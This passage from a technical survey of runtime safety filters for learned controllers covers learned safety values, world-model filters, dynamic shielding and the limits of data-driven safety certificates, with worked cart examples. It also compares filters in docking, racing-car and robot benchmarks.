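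A rule that never visits the goal earns a point every second step, for a total of γ/(1 − γ²), or 99.75 with γ = 0.995. Miller and colleagues give 1/(1 − γ) instead, which would require a point at every step. Visiting the goal means missing one point, which counts less the later the visit happens.

| Rounds before visiting the goal | Score lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.365 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

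However many rounds a rule waits, another rule can wait one round longer and score more. The scores approach 99.75, but a rule can reach that score only by never visiting the goal, which breaks the requirement.

Safety rules don't cause this problem because every violation happens at a specific step. If each safe run in a series shares more of its initial steps with the next, the run they approach is also safe. But runs that visit the goal later and later can approach a run that never visits it.

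The designer can accept a nearly optimal rule. If the rule has a 1 percent chance of selecting the backup controller at each visit to the start state, the system is certain to reach the goal eventually and the rule scores 98.75. Reaching the goal takes 100 rounds on average, but there is no upper limit.

Setting a deadline is a firmer solution because it turns the requirement into a safety rule, as it did for the robot that has to recharge. If the deadline is 400 steps, the designer can add a step counter to the state. The plant is still finite, so a best rule exists, and under that rule the plant visits the goal at the last opportunity. The racing car's two-unit limit on the kerbs works the same way.

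## Working without equations for the plant

The penalty method needs no equations for the plant, but most of the other methods described so far do. Needing equations is a problem when nobody can describe the plant exactly, as with a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, or when a machine's supplier provides a simulator but no equations.

### What each method must know

| Method | Untrusted controller | Backup controller | Plant |
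|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable set computed in advance | Present command | Model | Model |
| Sandboxing, SOTER | Nothing | Model | Model |
| Black-Box Simplex | Present command | Proposed commands | Model |
| Barrier function designed by hand | Present command | Not needed | Equations |
| Shield | Proposed action | Not needed | Finite abstraction |
| Penalty-trained switching rule | Must be able to run it | Must be able to run it | Simulator |
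| Learned safety value | Present command | Learned with the value | Simulator or recorded data |
| Dynamic shielding | Proposed action | Not needed | Records of past runs |
| Data-driven barrier | Present command | Not needed | Samples and a bound on how fast the dynamics vary |

Black-Box Simplex needs no model of either controller because it checks only the commands they propose. Mehmood and colleagues do assume an accurate plant model, as they say traditional control theory does. If the plant has no disturbances, the checker only has to simulate each command sequence, so a simulator could replace the equations. With disturbances, it has to compute reachable sets, which usually requires equations. The 2023 table has a single column for the plant and both controllers, so its "No" for Black-Box Simplex does not show that the method needs no controller models.

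The penalty-trained rule has a "Yes" in that column, but it needs a lot of simulation. Miller and colleagues trained each rule for about 4 million steps. At the cart's ten steps a second, that is more than four and a half days of continuous driving, including the crashes from which the rule learns about the penalty. The simulation also has to include both controllers, so an engineer who changes either one should train and test the rule again.

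### Learning a safety value from a simulator

A learned safety value depends only on the plant. It approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi value V(x), the smallest future margin under the best possible control. Without disturbances, the exact value satisfies

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of V(next state) }

where g is the present margin, such as the cart's gap d. A learner can try a command in the simulator and observe the next state, so it doesn't need the equations that produced it.

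However, this equation has more than one solution. Suppose a network starts by estimating −5 for every state of the cart. For any cart that has not yet hit the wall, the right-hand side is min{d, −5} = −5, so applying the equation leaves the wrong estimate unchanged.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted safety Bellman equation is

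V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min { g(x), max over u of V(next state) }

Applying the right-hand side to any two estimates multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. With γ = 0.99, one update raises the estimate for a cart 15 m from the wall from −5 to −4.8.

In practice, the learner usually estimates a value Q(x, u) for each pair of state and command. After trying command u in state x and observing the next state x′, it calculates a target y and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

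y = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min { g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [y − Q(x, u)]

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose the cart is 15 m from the wall, the best estimate for the next state is 3, and γ is 0.99. The target is 0.15 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.12. If the old estimate was 2 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.112. For a plant with many state variables, a neural network stores the estimates and training adjusts its weights.

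Hsu and colleagues point out that the margin g provides information about near misses as well as failures, so the learner gets a useful signal from every run. A method that records only whether a failure occurred needs many crashes to learn from, and it learns slowly because crashes are rare.

#### The effect of the discount

Discounting makes the value too optimistic. For a cart that brakes as it approaches the wall, the discounted value is a weighted average of the gaps along the way instead of the smallest gap. The table shows the effect at 10 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, assuming that the learner finds the exact solution and that the simulator records how far past the wall the cart would go.

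| γ | Smallest gap rated safe at 10 m/s | Speed at the wall despite full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 m | 6.9 m/s |
| 0.99 | 9.3 m | 2.6 m/s |
| 0.999 | 9.9 m | 0.8 m/s |
| Undiscounted | 10 m | 0 |

Learners therefore often start with a lower γ and raise it towards 1 during training. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the usual discounted equation a good but inexact approximation of the true one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a different discounted equation whose only solution matches its Hamilton–Jacobi value exactly. In its numerical experiments, the boundaries of the learned sets were close to those from a conventional Hamilton–Jacobi calculation. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted equation for plants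 with disturbances, in which the controller has to do well against the worst disturbance.

Learning from one step at a time also has drawbacks. Each update passes information about a crash back only one step, and errors in the estimate for the next state carry over into the estimate for the present one. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a random number of steps, n. Its target combines the worst margin observed over those n steps with the estimate for the state that follows them. That estimate is included only with probability δⁿ, where δ is less than 1, which makes the updates converge. A separate parameter λ sets the average number of steps at 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 for λ = 0.99. The designer can therefore look further ahead without losing convergence, whereas raising γ towards 1 makes the ordinary updates converge more slowly.

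Chen and colleagues tested their method on a humanoid robot with 37 joints, in simulation and on hardware. It estimated the boundary of the safe set and the size of the margin more accurately than one-step learning. The method evaluates a fixed controller, so for a backup controller it estimates the recoverable set instead of the largest safe set. They assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a recorded run would stay safe, and they acknowledge that this assumption can bias the results.

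### Approximation error and the simulated escape

A filter that relies on a learned value has no safety proof, because the network can be wrong in some states. If the network overestimates V by one metre near the boundary, a cart at 10 m/s can come within 9 m of the wall. It then hits the wall at 3.2 m/s despite full braking.

A designer can reduce this risk by requiring the estimate to stay above a margin ε instead of zero. Oh and colleagues, whose filters for simulated cars appeared in the previous section, compared reward and violations at several margins for their value-based filter. They chose 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for the other, but some violations remained. A margin is enough only if it exceeds the error in every state the plant can reach and the learned backup controller works from those states, but tests can cover only some of them.

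A filter can restore the guarantee by simulating an escape to a safe stop before it accepts each command, as the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues did. If the simulated escape fails, the learned backup controller takes over, and its escape from the present state has already passed the check at an earlier step. An error in the network can then cause an unnecessary intervention but not a crash.

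The backup controller does not have to be perfect, or even designed for stopping. Oh and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps to avoid obstacles, and it learned to slow down near them or turn on the spot until they were out of sight. Once the simulated car had almost stopped, the filter assumed zero torque from then on.

Safety now depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator uses a braking rate of 5 m/s² but the real brakes deliver only 4.8, the filter accepts a command that leaves the cart 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The cart then hits the wall at 2 m/s. A single simulation also covers only one sequence of disturbances. Hsu and colleagues describe two ways to account for others. The filter can compute a reachable set for the whole escape, which requires bounds on the disturbances, or it can simulate many random disturbances, which gives only a probability of safety.

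### Filters built on learned world models

Some plants don't even have a good simulator. A world model, a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict the results of actions, can then take the simulator's place. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how an action will change that state.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used this approach for a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. They trained a world model on recorded robot data and a failure classifier on labelled images. A learner then solved the discounted safety equation using only the world model's predictions, so it needed no further real spills. The resulting filter corrected a human operator's movements when they would have caused a spill,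 and otherwise left the operator free to grasp, move and pull up the bag.

Across all tests, the filter reduced failures by 63.6 percent compared with a controller that had learned by imitation, a large improvement but far from a guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In one experiment, they limited each predicted run to 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from that data.

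*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that world models can hallucinate in situations missing from their training data. A filter may then approve an action because the model wrongly predicts a safe result. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes an earlier method, UNISafe, which treats a latent state as unsafe if the predictions of several networks differ too much. The 2026 paper's own filter compares recent predictions with what happened and uses the errors to set a region of uncertainty around the latent state. It acts on the lowest safety value in that region, so it becomes more cautious as the errors grow. It can respond only after an error has appeared, which may be too late if the first sign of ice is a cart that fails to slow down.

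#### When safe and unsafe states look the same

A world model may also discard information that matters for safety. If it maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state, a filter that uses only the latent state cannot distinguish them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how often this forces a filter to block safe actions.

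The latent states and actions are divided into cells, and the "overlap" is the share of recorded safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 80 of 1,000 safe actions do, the overlap is 8 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 8 percent of the safe actions to refuse every unsafe one. Three designs were compared on a visual navigation task: a safety classifier added to a finished world model, a world model trained with safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

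All three filters used conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from known examples. The designer chooses δ, the maximum probability of accepting an unsafe action, and collects n unsafe actions that were not used in training. The filter gives each action a danger score. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. With 999 unsafe actions and δ = 1 percent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A 1 percent limit requires at least 99 unsafe examples.

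The limit holds even for a poor classifier, which refuses safe actions more often. But the limit assumes that new unsafe actions are exchangeable with the examples, meaning roughly that they come from the same distribution. This assumption may fail if engineers retrain the untrusted controller and it starts making different mistakes. The limit also applies to each unsafe action separately. If the controller proposes 100 unsafe actions and the filter has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each, the filter has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one.

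### Inferring a shield from observed behaviour

An ordinary shield requires a finite model of the plant. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build this model while a controller learns. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It records each sequence of actions and observations, and arranges the sequences in a tree. Each node represents one history.
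2. It merges nodes if their recorded futures are compatible. The result is a finite model that reproduces everything observed so far.
3. It combines this model with the safety rule and solves the resulting game, as for an ordinary shield.
4. The controller continues learning with the new shield, which produces more data.

Merging lets the shield block some dangerous actions before the controller has tried them. Suppose the cart once crashed after accelerating close to the wall. If the program merges another history with the one before that crash, the shield blocks acceleration after either history. But two histories can look alike only because there is little data about them, and merging them may block a harmless action. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two histories only if the histories share a long enough recorded future.

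They also treat untried actions as safe, because otherwise the first shield would block almost everything and the controller could not learn. The shield therefore can't prevent the first accident of a new kind unless merging has revealed the danger.

The safety theorem requires the inferred model to include all the behaviour of the real system. Waga and colleagues argue that the program eventually learns enough to block every unsafe action if the controller tries all the actions the shield allows and the training episodes are long enough to cover every state. They also assume that the plant always responds the same way to the same actions by the controller and the environment. The guarantee therefore applies only in the limit, and nobody can tell from the data alone when the program has learned enough.

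The experiments compared dynamic shielding with unshielded learning and with safe padding, an earlier method that also works without a plant model. They covered seven tasks, including the water tank, a taxi, a walking route beside a road and a racing car, with 30 controllers trained for each task and method. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired events in every task. In the racing task, it had about 77 percent fewer such episodes than unshielded learning and about 70 percent fewer than safe padding.

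Many accidents still occurred with dynamic shielding in some tasks. In one, a robot that shared a small grid with another robot averaged 6,996 undesired episodes without a shield and 5,623 with dynamic shielding, which would still be unacceptable on real hardware.

The shield's effect on the finished controllers varied. For the taxi, the share of test episodes without undesired events rose from 57 to 100 percent with the shield. For the robot on the grid, it fell from 80 to 73 percent, and the reward also fell. Waga and colleagues think the shield blocked some useful exploration there. The method added up to about two and a half hours to training.

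### Why finite data cannot certify safety forever

If a safe plant can reach a state that is missing from the recorded data, a program that uses only those data cannot certify that the plant will stay safe forever without also certifying an unsafe plant. Call the safe plant A, and let plant B behave exactly like A except in the missing state, from which every command leads to the unsafe set. Both plants could have produced the same data, so the program must give the same result for both. A program that never certifies an unsafe plant therefore cannot certify A.

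For the cart, B could have an oil patch where no test included braking. More tests would shrink the untested stretches, but a continuous track always has some left. Longer tests don't solve the problem either, because brakes that worked for a million stops can fail on the next one.

The argument doesn't apply if the data cover every combination of state and command. On its grid of 5 cm cells, the cart has about 82,000 states and three commands, so about 246,000 trials could cover every combination. But drawing any conclusion from one trial of each means assuming that the cart will respond the same way next time, which the data can't prove.

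### Bounds on how fast the dynamics vary

Assumptions about the plant are thus unavoidable. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) makes this point for controllers designed directly from data. It calls an assumption of continuity inevitable and explains that continuity alone is not enough, because a continuous function can still change arbitrarily fast between two samples. Data-driven methods therefore often assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the plant's response can differ between two nearby states:

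‖f(x, u) − f(y, u)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

Suppose an engineer measures the cart's full braking as 5 m/s² at points 1 m apart along the track, and knows that it changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre. No place is more than half a metre from a measurement, so the cart can brake at 4.75 m/s² or more everywhere. It can therefore always stop from 10 m/s within 10.53 m. Measurements every 10 cm would reduce this distance to 10.05 m. But if an oil patch cuts braking from 5 to 1 m/s² within 10 cm, braking changes by 40 m/s² per metre, which breaks the assumed limit, and the calculation no longer guarantees that the cart will stop in time.

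*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses this principle to find a barrier and a safe set from samples of single steps, without a plant model. It assumes a known value of L. An overestimate is safe but makes the safe set smaller or requires more samples. As with grids, the number of samples needed for a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

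*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) similarly constructs safe sets from recorded trajectories. Its method also plans experiments that stay inside the current safe set while gathering data to enlarge it, which could help an engineer who has only the real cart. The method requires a Lipschitz constant, so the paper calls it "not completely model-free".

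The constant L may come from physical knowledge, such as the properties of the track surface. Several methods also estimate it from data, but the estimate can again miss states the system hasn't visited. The steepest change between two samples gives only a lower bound on L, and an unsampled oil patch could make L much larger.

### What statistical certificates provide

Statistical methods limit the probability that the data are misleading. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) samples many states, records several random outcomes from each, and searches for a function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Its theorem also requires an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant, which the paper suggests estimating with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

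The related *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, with a confidence level. For example, the result might be 99 percent confidence that the plant stays safe with a probability of at least 95 percent. The 95 percent accounts for random disturbances while the plant runs, and the 99 percent accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative data, so at most one data set in a hundred should produce a false bound.

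The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts such guarantees with stronger ones that allow no violations and depend on a Lipschitz constant. It notes that both kinds require engineers to restart the plant repeatedly from chosen states, which can be difficult and slow. Engineers can restart a simulator from any state, but the certificate then applies to the simulator rather than the plant.

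#### Runs without a failure

The simplest statistical certificate comes from counting complete runs. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who sees none can find the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 runs produce no failures, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03 percent, because with a higher rate there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million, the engineer would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

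The bound applies only to runs of the same length under the same conditions. Suppose each test run lasts one minute and the cart then works a ten-hour shift. Even if every minute of the shift were like a fresh test, a failure rate at the bound would give a 16 percent chance of at least one failure per shift. The brakes may also heat up during the shift in a way that never happens in short tests. Similarly, a bound from 10,000 runs on a dry track doesn't apply to a wet track.

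A valid bound also requires new runs after the designer has chosen the network. If the designer used test results to choose among candidates, as Miller and colleagues did, the chosen network may have passed those tests by luck. The bound covers only the untrusted controller used in the new runs, so replacing that controller requires another set of runs.

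## Testing the methods on the same system

A safety filter's test results depend heavily on its backup controller. Suppose a tester gives the SOTER rule the cart's full brakes but gives the recoverable-set rule the gentle backup controller. At 10 m/s, SOTER leaves the untrusted controller in control until the wall is 14.2 m away, while the recoverable-set rule blocks full acceleration from 23.1 m, so SOTER looks far more permissive. With full brakes for both, the recoverable-set rule doesn't block full acceleration until 12.05 m, which makes it the more permissive of the two.

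A fair test therefore fixes the plant, both controllers, the starting states, the disturbances and the computing budget, and changes only the filter. The filter's tuning constants also affect the results. The cart's barrier filter begins to limit acceleration 30 m from the wall with α = 1 and about 12 m from it with α = 10, so a tester can make the same method look very cautious or very permissive by choosing α. Testing several settings is more informative than testing one.

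### What to measure

A test should measure whether the plant does its job as well as count violations, because a filter can prevent every violation by keeping the plant from doing that job. *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares several barrier filters from the same starting states. One was safe in every run but never reached the goal. Another always reached the goal and was safe in 88 percent of runs, but it changed the commands about nine times as much as the filter the paper proposes.

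That last figure comes from only the 13 starting states from which every filter finished safely, not counting filters that never did so from any state. The restriction is sensible because the total change to the commands grows during a run, so a filter that crashed early would otherwise seem to intervene very little.

Measuring how close the system comes to an obstacle can distinguish between filters that all succeed. Three settings of the proposed filter succeeded from nearly every starting point, but the median smallest distance to an obstacle was 60 percent larger with the most cautious setting than with the least cautious.

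Tests should report the maximum decision time as well as the mean. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a remotely operated robot away from the wrong switch. On average, solving the optimisation problem took about 0.5 milliseconds and the whole control loop took about 9 milliseconds, within its 20-millisecond period. But the longest loop took 36.8 milliseconds, and 461 loops overran. The robot never touched the wrong switch in 12 attempts, so the overruns would not have been apparent from the success rate or the mean time.

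### Five scenarios with a leader and followers

Miller and colleagues compared their learned switching rule with two rules that look ahead. One computes an over-approximation of the reachable states, and the other only simulates a few possible futures. In all five scenarios, one or more followers track a point behind a leader without coming too close to it:

- In cruise control, the vehicles move along a straight line.
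- Dubins vehicles, a simple model of vehicles that steer in a plane, follow a leader driving in circles.
- A second Dubins scenario adds an obstacle.
- An aircraft follows another through three-dimensional space, past the ground and buildings.
- Four aircraft follow a leader in a V formation, and a single rule switches all four.

The learned rule was trained on the first variation of each scenario. The table shows how often the untrusted controller was in charge and how long the average decision took.

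| Scenario, first variation | Use: learned | Use: reachability | Use: simulation | Time: learned | Time: reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 54.3% | 12.1% | 69.8% | 3.6 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Dubins | 53.3% | 35.6% | 69% | 3.3 ms | 39.9 ms |
| Dubins with obstacle | 52.8% | 77.9% | 51.6% | 3.4 ms | 97.2 ms |
| Aircraft | 89.0% | 64.6% | 66.2% | 3.8 ms | 193 ms |
| Fleet | 46.7% | 53.8% | Not reported | 6.2 ms | 876 ms |

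The learned rule did best with the single aircraft. It used the untrusted controller much more than the other rules and decided about 50 times faster than the reachability rule. The reachability rule would have been too slow for the cart's 0.1-second steps. The learned rule's method is inherently faster because it only has to evaluate a small neural network. Miller and colleagues report only mean times, so the table does not show whether any rule would always meet a deadline.

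With an obstacle, and in the fleet, the reachability rule used the untrusted controller more than the learned rule did, so the learned rule was not optimal there. The results suggest the same for the Dubins vehicles without an obstacle, where the simulation rule used the untrusted controller in 65 to 69 percent of steps, compared with 48 to 53 percent for the learned rule, and had no violation in any of the three variations.

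The reachability columns also mix two different rules. The team checked against a recoverable set only in cruise control. In the other scenarios they checked against the unsafe set, which gives no guarantee. Some of the low use in cruise control therefore results from enforcing a guarantee, while the 77.9 percent with an obstacle comes from a rule without one. In that run, the reachability rule came within 32 milliseconds of a collision and the learned rule within 194. Without the obstacle, the learned rule had the smaller margin, 86 milliseconds against 153 for the reachability rule.

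#### One hundred random runs

The team also tested the learned and reachability rules in 100 runs with random parameters for each scenario, and neither rule failed. With 95 percent confidence, this shows only that the failure rate in such runs is at most about 3 percent. A rule that failed once in 100 runs on average would have a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure.

The random runs show how much the starting states matter. With the Dubins vehicles, the reachability rule's use of the untrusted controller was 7.4 percent in the random runs, compared with 20 to 36 percent in the three fixed variations. Yet under this rule the follower stayed much nearer the leader, at a mean distance of 99 units compared with 177 under the learned rule. A designer who cared about keeping formation might prefer the reachability rule, even though it used the untrusted controller less.

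The choice of reward also affected the results. In cruise control, Miller and colleagues trained a second rule to stay near the target point instead of maximising use of the untrusted controller. Use of that controller fell from 65.3 to 5.6 percent, and the follower stayed slightly closer to the leader.

#### A violation that the proof rules out

In the second variation of cruise control, the reachability rule's lowest time to collision was −19 seconds, and a negative value indicates a violation. Miller and colleagues call violations by the two lookahead rules unsurprising and refer to their three-state example. But that example doesn't apply here, because the reachability rule used a formula for the recoverable set. Either one of the safety proof's assumptions failed or the table entry is a mistake.

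The starting state is the most likely explanation, because the second variation changed the follower's initial position and speed. The follower may have started where only hard braking could prevent a violation. When the follower is ahead of its target point, the untrusted controller brakes as hard as it can. The backup controller's braking depends on the errors in position and speed, so it can be gentler. The learned rule stayed safe from the same start, perhaps because it could use the untrusted controller's braking, while the reachability rule relied on the backup.

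A log of the run would show the cause of the violation. If the first state lies outside the recoverable set, the run was not a fair test of the rule. If the plant leaves the set under the backup controller, the formula is wrong. If it leaves under the untrusted controller, the fault is in the prediction or the check. The time to collision of −19 seconds does not show how serious the violation was. Time to collision is normally distance divided by closing speed, so even a slight overlap gives a large number when the speeds are almost equal.

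### Switching and barrier filters in spacecraft docking

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested four filters, one for each combination of two design choices. A filter either switches controllers or corrects commands with a barrier, and it either uses a formula for the safe set or simulates a backup controller from the present state.

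In the simulation, a 12-kilogram spacecraft approached another from 9.85 km away. It had to stay below 10 m/s along each axis and below a speed limit that fell as it got closer. The untrusted controller was aggressive and ignored both limits.

| Filter | Relative computing time | Behaviour at the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, formula | 1.00 | Kept the spacecraft on the limit |
| Barrier, formula | 3.25 | Intervened earlier and never reached the limit |
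| Switching, simulated backup | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Barrier, simulated backup | 13.33 | Looked identical to the other barrier filter |

All four methods kept the spacecraft safe. The barrier filters intervened earlier because the barrier condition restricts commands before the plant reaches the boundary.

The chattering came partly from the backup controller, not only from switching. The two switching filters used different backups. With the formula, the backup computed the command that held the spacecraft exactly on the limit, so handing over to it caused little disturbance. With simulation, the backup steered towards a parking orbit, where the spacecraft could stay without using fuel. This pulled the spacecraft away from the limit, and the untrusted controller then pushed it back. Dunlap and colleagues did not test the switching filters with the same backup, so their results do not show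 how much of the chattering the simulated check caused.

The computing times also depend on the prediction horizon. The simulated filters predicted only five seconds of backup control, during which the thrusters can change the speed along an axis by about 0.4 m/s. Five seconds is too short to show that a spacecraft far from any parking orbit would reach one. Dunlap and colleagues note that a longer prediction would extend the guarantee but take longer to compute. They recommend a formula where one exists, switching where computing power is scarce, and barriers for physical tests and operation where the computer is fast enough.

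### Racing cars with and without the filter

The one-tenth-scale racing car described earlier switches controllers when its reachable set over the next second touches an obstacle. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested it with four learned controllers in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. The car crashed 93 times in 1,440 simulated one-minute runs. More than half of these crashes happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, under the two controllers that had learned by imitation. Extending the one-second horizon eliminated them in later runs.

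The real car did not crash in any of its 80 runs, but those runs were easier because the track had no obstacles and the car drove at 0.5 or 1 m/s. But the track was much narrower than the simulated one, so the filter kept predicting collisions with the walls. A controller that drove 94 percent of the time in simulation at 0.5 m/s drove only about 12 percent of the time on the real track. In every hardware setting, the backup controller drove at least 73 percent of the time on average, so the lack of crashes mainly reflects how well the backup drove.

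In their extended study, Musau and colleagues tested three untrusted controllers in simulated races against other cars. The first controller followed the centre line, the second steered for the largest gap and the third was a neural network that worked from camera images. Each had 60 runs with the filter and 60 without.

| Untrusted controller | Runs with a collision, no filter | Runs with a collision, with filter |
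|---|---|---|
| Centre line | 34 | 0 |
| Largest gap | 6 | 10 |
| Neural network | 41 | 12 |

The filter helped greatly overall, but the gap-following controller crashed more often with it. All ten of its crashes with the filter happened at 0.5 m/s in races with the smaller number of cars, where it had no crashes without the filter. At higher speeds, the filter prevented all of its crashes.

Musau and colleagues do not explain this reversal, and they write that collisions decreased for this controller too. The backup controller may be the cause. It was a version of the same gap-following program limited to 0.3 m/s, and it stopped completely within half a metre of an obstacle. The other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so a car that had kept pace with them may have got in their way once the filter slowed or stopped it.

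The ten crashes may also be little more than one event repeated. Each setting had five runs, and in the two settings with crashes, the share of commands rated safe varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points between runs. Runs this similar provide much less evidence than runs from different starting states would.

The same study measures how the assumed accuracy of the model affects the results. When the car's position was known exactly, the neural network was in control 80 percent of the time if the filter treated the model's parameters as exact, and 45 percent if it allowed for parameter errors of up to 30 percent. The share was under 2 percent when the filter allowed for parameter errors of up to 45 percent and for uncertainty about the car's position. The switching method stayed the same, yet these differences are as large as those between methods in the five scenarios of Miller and colleagues.

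### Three filters with the same backup controller

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They gave three filters the same plant, untrusted controller, backup controller and backup horizon:

- The backup-based barrier filter corrects commands so that the backup controller could always take over now.
- Model predictive shielding simulates one step under the untrusted controller, followed by the backup controller. It allows the step if the whole path is safe and ends in a set known to be permanently safe.
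- A filter called gatekeeper makes the same check for many switching times. It lets the untrusted controller continue if any of these times gives a safe path.

In one simulated task, a robot had to travel along a hallway while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through it. The backup controller drove the robot to a side pocket and kept it there. In the other task, a car drove along a motorway, and its backup controller moved it to a designated lane.

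| Filter | Commands unchanged, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Commands unchanged, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup-based barrier | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then went on to the goal. Since everything else was the same, this difference comes from the search over switching times. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, provided gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one step.

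Computing time depended on the programming rather than the method. In the hallway, gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per decision when it checked the switching times one after another. When it checked them in parallel, it took 1.3 milliseconds, the same as model predictive shielding.

The size of gatekeeper's advantage depends on the backup controller. On the motorway, the car's own lane was clear, but a moving obstacle occupied the lane between that lane and the backup lane. A backup controller that braked in the car's own lane might have passed the check at once, leaving gatekeeper little to gain. Kim and colleagues warn that a poor backup controller can hide the differences between filters, and that a short search makes gatekeeper behave almost like model predictive shielding.

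The cart shows both effects. Suppose its backup controller brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the untrusted controller lets the cart coast at 10 m/s until it is 10 m from the wall, then brakes at 5 m/s². Model predictive shielding switches to the backup once the cart is less than 21 m from the wall. At that point, gatekeeper finds a safe path only if it searches about 3.1 seconds ahead, because the untrusted controller will take that long to stop the cart. With a backup that brakes at 5 m/s², both filters let the untrusted controller run until the cart is 11 m from the wall.

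The extra freedom also carries a risk that these tests did not measure. In states that only gatekeeper accepts, switching to the backup one step later would fail the check. Safety then depends on the untrusted controller continuing as predicted, or on the filter replaying the predicted commands. A test with a sudden fault in the untrusted controller would show how large this risk is.

### Recent tests on robots

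In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) designed a filter for robots that learn movements from demonstrations and tried it on a robot arm. An ordinary distance barrier can interfere when the robot is close to an obstacle, even if the learned movement would pass it safely. Their filter predicts the whole path under the learned controller and intervenes only if that path would enter the obstacle. It also avoids a known fault of distance barriers, which can leave a robot stuck when it approaches an obstacle head-on. To gain these advantages, the method needs a model of the learned controller.

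*ORN-CBF* (2025) reports that, on a wheeled robot, three planners without a separate filter succeeded in 20, 40 and 70 percent of runs, while two learned barrier filters succeeded in all of theirs. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the test used ten random obstacle layouts and that both filters corrected the commands of one of the planners. The planners made 20 decisions a second and the filters 200, so some of the improvement may come from reacting ten times as often. The filters can run faster because their calculation is simpler.

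Ten layouts are also too few to rank the better performers. If the best planner and a filter were equally reliable and failed three times in their 20 combined runs, all three failures would be the planner's about one time in ten. The test can't distinguish between the two filters at all.

The definition of a collision can change the results as much as the choice of filter does. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests filters for robots whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The paper's own filter reduced collisions from 66 to 27 percent of episodes, and a competing filter called AEGIS reduced them to 36 percent. When the team counted only episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard, the ranking stayed the same, but the rates were 54 percent without a filter, 13 percent with the paper's filter and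 24 percent with AEGIS.

A third filter, OSCBF, had collisions in 49 percent of episodes under the broader definition. It corrects the torques in the robot's joints, whereas the paper's filter corrects the requested movements. According to the paper, this result does not show that correcting torques protects less well, because the two filters used different envelopes, the simplified shapes that represent the robot's body.
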